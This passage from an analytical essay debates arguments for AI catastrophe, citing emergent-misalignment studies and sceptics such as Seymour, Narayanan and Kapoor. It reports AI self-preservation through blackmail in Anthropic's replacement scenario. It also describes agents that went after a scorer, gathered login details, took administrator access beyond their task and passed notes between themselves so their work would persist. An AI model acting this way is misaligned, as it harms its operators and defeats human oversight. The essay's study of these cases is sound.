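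*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with much smaller models that anyone can download. The researchers trained them on other kinds of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned. OpenAI's researchers also reproduced the effect and found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo it.

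These experiments support one step in the argument for AI catastrophe, the claim that training can give a model tendencies its makers neither wanted nor expected. A sceptic can accept that without trusting any company. But the models only produced nasty text, the researchers had deliberately trained them on bad examples, and the behaviour was easy to correct.

In a more famous experiment in 2025, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails indicating that it would soon be taken offline and that the person responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, but Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail him or accept its replacement, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*. The Jerusalem Post gives a blackmail rate as high as 96 percent and reports similar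 behaviour in other companies' models.

Francesca Gomez (2025) reran the scenario on ten models for *Adapting Insider Risk mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*. The models resorted to blackmail in about 39 percent of runs. When she gave them a way to report the problem, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review, the figure fell to about 1 percent. So the behaviour is real and others can reproduce it, but it depends heavily on whether the model has a harmless alternative.

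Gulf News reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic now attributes the blackmail to online text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly describe modern AI as an enormous body of human writing that can tell its own story and act it out, rather than as a god or a parrot. If they are right, companies may be able to change the behaviour by changing the text. Until they do, an agent that acts out a story about a saboteur on real computers still causes damage.

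### Can a program have a goal?

Richard Seymour would object to much of this vocabulary, because he denies that a language model has goals of its own. In Jacobin, he compares the model to a thermostat or a motion detector, and grants only that talking about its goals can help researchers predict its output, an approach philosophers call the "intentional stance". He complains that people who warn of extinction then treat these ascribed goals as able to generate further ones, such as self-preservation.

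Other critics make the same complaint about "messages". When AI agents were posting on Moltbook, a forum for such agents, in early 2026, deBoer objected in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* that they were only feeding each other prompts. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* describes the Hugging Face attack as a simulation of thought that copied hacker games and encountered terrible security, though it also calls the breach "extremely bad".

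Skeptics are right to distrust the agents' words. The investigators quote an agent that wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the others' messages, but that isn't evidence that it felt excited. The stronger evidence is what the agents did. Posts on Moltbook led mostly to more posts, but the messages agents exchanged in July led to thousands of actions that the victim could find in its own logs.

Seymour's argument about causes is weaker. A thermostat's setting is a physical state that makes the heating come on, whether or not we call it a goal. Similarly, something in the trained models caused the agents to keep working towards a passing score. Seymour would need to show that it could not lead them to adopt new aims along the way, and the attack is evidence that it could. While working towards the score, the agents sought information about the scorer, then login details, then deeper access to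 Hugging Face, and OpenAI had assigned none of these steps. One agent also passed its notes to another that had the same task and more computing time left, so the project did not depend on any single program continuing to run.

According to Internazionale's summary, Seymour thinks the agents only did what OpenAI had set them up to do. That view is also hard to reconcile with instructions that ruled out every method except one.

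In *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, a Talking Points Memo columnist ignores what the programs supposedly wanted and looks only at what they did. He compares giving them instructions to drafting a contract, because people can always find ways to follow a contract's wording while defeating its purpose. Researchers can also focus on behavior. In follow-up tests, Anthropic looked for acts such as altering records or hiding a code change, which anyone can count without deciding whether a model has a mind.

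We can count harm that has already happened, but a forecast of extinction is about systems that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* disagrees because whether a machine really wants things affects what it will do next. This is a better objection than Seymour's. Stockfish plays to win, but it has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be as narrow, and experiments on today's models cannot settle the question.

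### Disputing the forecasts on their merits

Some of the best-known sceptics make arguments that don't depend on anyone's motives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because their owners had to reorganise the work around it. They distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. They argue that a machine that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. They would therefore put less effort into stopping dangerous AI from existing and more into helping society withstand it.

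In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence must follow. One reason for their doubt is a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their argument is stronger because results from better models could prove this claim wrong.

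The events of July count both for and against this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to withhold power from systems that misbehave. But on 4 July, after agents had caused an outage at OpenAI, the company's staff learned that agents had gained administrator access to the shared software store. They paused some tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved new experiments on 7 July. The next day agents were using the new store to communicate. In the view's favour, ordinary defences eventually worked. Hugging Face locked the agents out, and a human reviewer rejected the malicious code in AISI's accident.

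In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus calls projections of imminent human-level AI far off the mark, and quotes the writer Casey Mock's view that the predictions of people who expect doom have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock's sharper criticism is that they worried for years about machines that disobey their makers and failed to foresee what the American government would do with obedient ones. Marcus fears that officials who believe the hype will use unreliable AI in war and cause enormous numbers of deaths. Leigh Phillips, writing in Jacobin, points out that there were real wolves where the boy cried wolf, so a record of false alarms doesn't rule out a real danger.

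Marcus's emphasis on unreliability weakens the case for a deliberate AI catastrophe more than for an accidental one. Agents that spend days trying to defeat a check nobody is running seem unlikely to carry out a secret plan against humanity, at least without becoming much more competent. They could still do great harm by mistake if someone gave them control of weapons. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, also expects harms short of extinction and thinks they are avoidable. He points out that many impressive AI systems, including those that drive cars and study proteins, have little to do with the giant language models that OpenAI and Anthropic build, so governments could slow those companies without stopping progress elsewhere in AI.
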